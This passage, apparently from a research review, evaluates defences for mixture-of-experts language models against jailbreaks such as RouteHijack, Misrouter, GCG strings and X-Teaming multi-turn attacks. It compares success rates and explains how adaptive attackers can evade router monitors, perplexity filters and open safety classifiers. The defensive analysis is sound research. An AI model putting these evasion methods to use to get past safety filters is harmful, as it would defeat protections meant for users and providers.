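The closest thing to a test of spreading refusal across experts is the extra training by Fei and colleagues, which made more experts likely to produce refusals and reduced ASR. But a comparison between existing models gives no sign that spreading refusal is enough by itself to help against prompt attacks. Te Lintelo and colleagues had to silence a far larger share of the experts in Mixtral than in Pangu-Pro-MoE to remove most refusals. Refusal therefore seems more widely spread in Mixtral, yet RouteHijack succeeded more often on Mixtral. This is only weak evidence, because the two models differ in many other ways, including safety training.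 Spreading refusal is more likely to hinder someone who downloads a model and disables its experts than someone who attacks it through prompts.

The other proposal is to detect requests that produce unusual router scores, which the provider can see even though customers can't. Routing carries relevant information, since te Lintelo and colleagues could usually tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by the selected experts alone.

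However, successful attacks don't always produce a clear change in routing. RouteHijack usually worked on Hunyuan-A13B even though the probability of refusal-associated experts rose slightly, and Misrouter's routing loss on gpt-oss-20b was almost the same as that of a plain request. A detector tuned to catch such small changes would probably flag many ordinary requests too.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. A provider could use these alarms to trigger a second, more careful check, but it couldn't reasonably block every flagged request.

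### Filtering requests and answers

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. An input filter checks a request before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the answer before the customer receives it. These filters work the same way for dense and MoE models because they don't use the router.

Llama-Guard-3-8B, which Fei and colleagues used as their judge, is a filter of this kind. A provider that ran it with the same settings on every answer would block all the answers they counted as successes, including those from the commercial services. This doesn't show that the filter would solve the problem, because any harmful answers it missed as a judge weren't counted as successes. The RASA study used a different model as its second judge because of reports that Llama-Guard-3 often misses successful jailbreaks.

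The commercial tests can't show how much filtering helped, because Fei and colleagues tested the services as customers find them, with any filters already in place. The low ASRs on GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus could be due to filters, safety training or both. A company that hosts an open MoE model could measure its filter's effect by sending the same attacks with the filter on and off, and could measure false alarms at the same time.

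Providers could also reject requests with high perplexity, because strings from GCG-style searches are usually hard for a language model to predict. The filter would need to check short stretches of text, since an average over a long prompt could hide a short string, but this would increase false alarms on code, rare names and unfamiliar languages. Fluent attacks would still get through. Hand-written jailbreaks accounted for most successes against commercial services, and in the BadMoE tests on Mixtral, a filter for unpredictable words barely affected triggers that the attackers had selected for fluency.

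RouteHijack's strings are simpler to block because each one can be reused across many requests. A provider that has seen a string can block it for every customer. An attacker can search for a new one, but that takes time and computation. Each filter also adds computation for the provider, and an output filter may have to delay the answer until it has enough text to judge.

Two other defences do not change the router. Marbut and colleagues found that a system prompt stressing safety weakened expert-level steering, although that attack changed the model's internal vectors and did not use an adversarial prompt. Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced GCG's success on dense models by shrinking the largest attention contributions, with little loss of general knowledge. This could also weaken routing attacks that depend on attention, but it would need to be tested on MoE models.

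### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can look strong only because the attack was designed for a different model. In a fair test, the attacker has a copy of the defended model and searches for a new attack, using an objective that takes the defence into account.

RASA came closest to such a test. The researchers ran a GCG-style search on OLMoE for strings that made the model comply while avoiding the retrained experts. ASR was 85% on the original model, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. This is good evidence that an attacker can't easily route around the repair, but it covers one attack on one small model. Having to avoid the retrained experts may also have weakened the search. An informed attacker would also try a search without that restriction and use whichever worked better.

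Conversations that adapt to the model's replies remain a serious problem. X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan an attack over several turns and revise it after each reply. RASA raised OLMoE's share of harmless answers to these attacks from 0% to 20%. A version of RASA trained on X-Teaming conversations raised it to between 45% and 55%, so about half of the attacks still succeeded. RASA did better against fixed conversations written by people. Training on such conversations raised the share of harmless answers on held-out examples from 18% to 68% for OLMoE and from 6% to 76% for Qwen3.

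Meng and colleagues tested SEAL against an attacker who has downloaded the defended model, knows that its shared experts are better protected, and therefore disables neurons only in the routed experts. The table shows the ASR under this attack for the original model and then the SEAL version.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 39.4% → 14.8% | 67.1% → 56.0% |
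| DeepSeek-MoE | 74.2% → 13.8% | 88.1% → 54.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 48.0% → 25.5% | 58.2% → 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.9% → 13.2% | 38.2% → 49.1% |

The defended version of Qwen3.5 was easier to attack than the original in both tests. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model's refusals depend mostly on routed experts, and that training its very small shared expert disrupted them. They recommend checking where a model's refusals come from before using SEAL. If the model is open, an attacker can also avoid the defence simply by downloading the original version. SEAL therefore offers more protection in a hosted service, or when a developer applies it before first releasing the model.

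Meng and colleagues report only one small test against prompt optimisation, using GCG on 50 AdvBench requests. The string raised ASR from 28% to 40% on the undefended model, left it at 8% with SEAL, and raised it from 6% to 14% with SEAL++. These differences amount to a handful of answers. They do not make clear whether they searched for new strings on the defended models, and they say their adaptive tests covered only an attacker's choice of which experts to disable.

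The same uncertainty affects Misrouter's countermeasures. If Fei and colleagues reused strings from the undefended model, a new search might restore much of the lost success. If they optimised new strings against each defence, the drop to 30% is much stronger evidence that the defences work. Filters also need testing against attacks optimised to evade them, because an attacker can download an open classifier such as Llama Guard and search for prompts whose answers it accepts. A provider's private filter is harder to include in the search, but the attacker can still learn from which requests it blocks.

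Neither RASA nor SEAL has results against RouteHijack or Misrouter. A test would require profiling the experts again after the defensive training, since their roles may have changed, and then optimising new attack strings on the defended model. Running plain GCG for the same number of steps as a comparison would show whether the defence stops routing attacks in particular or makes the model harder to jailbreak by any method.
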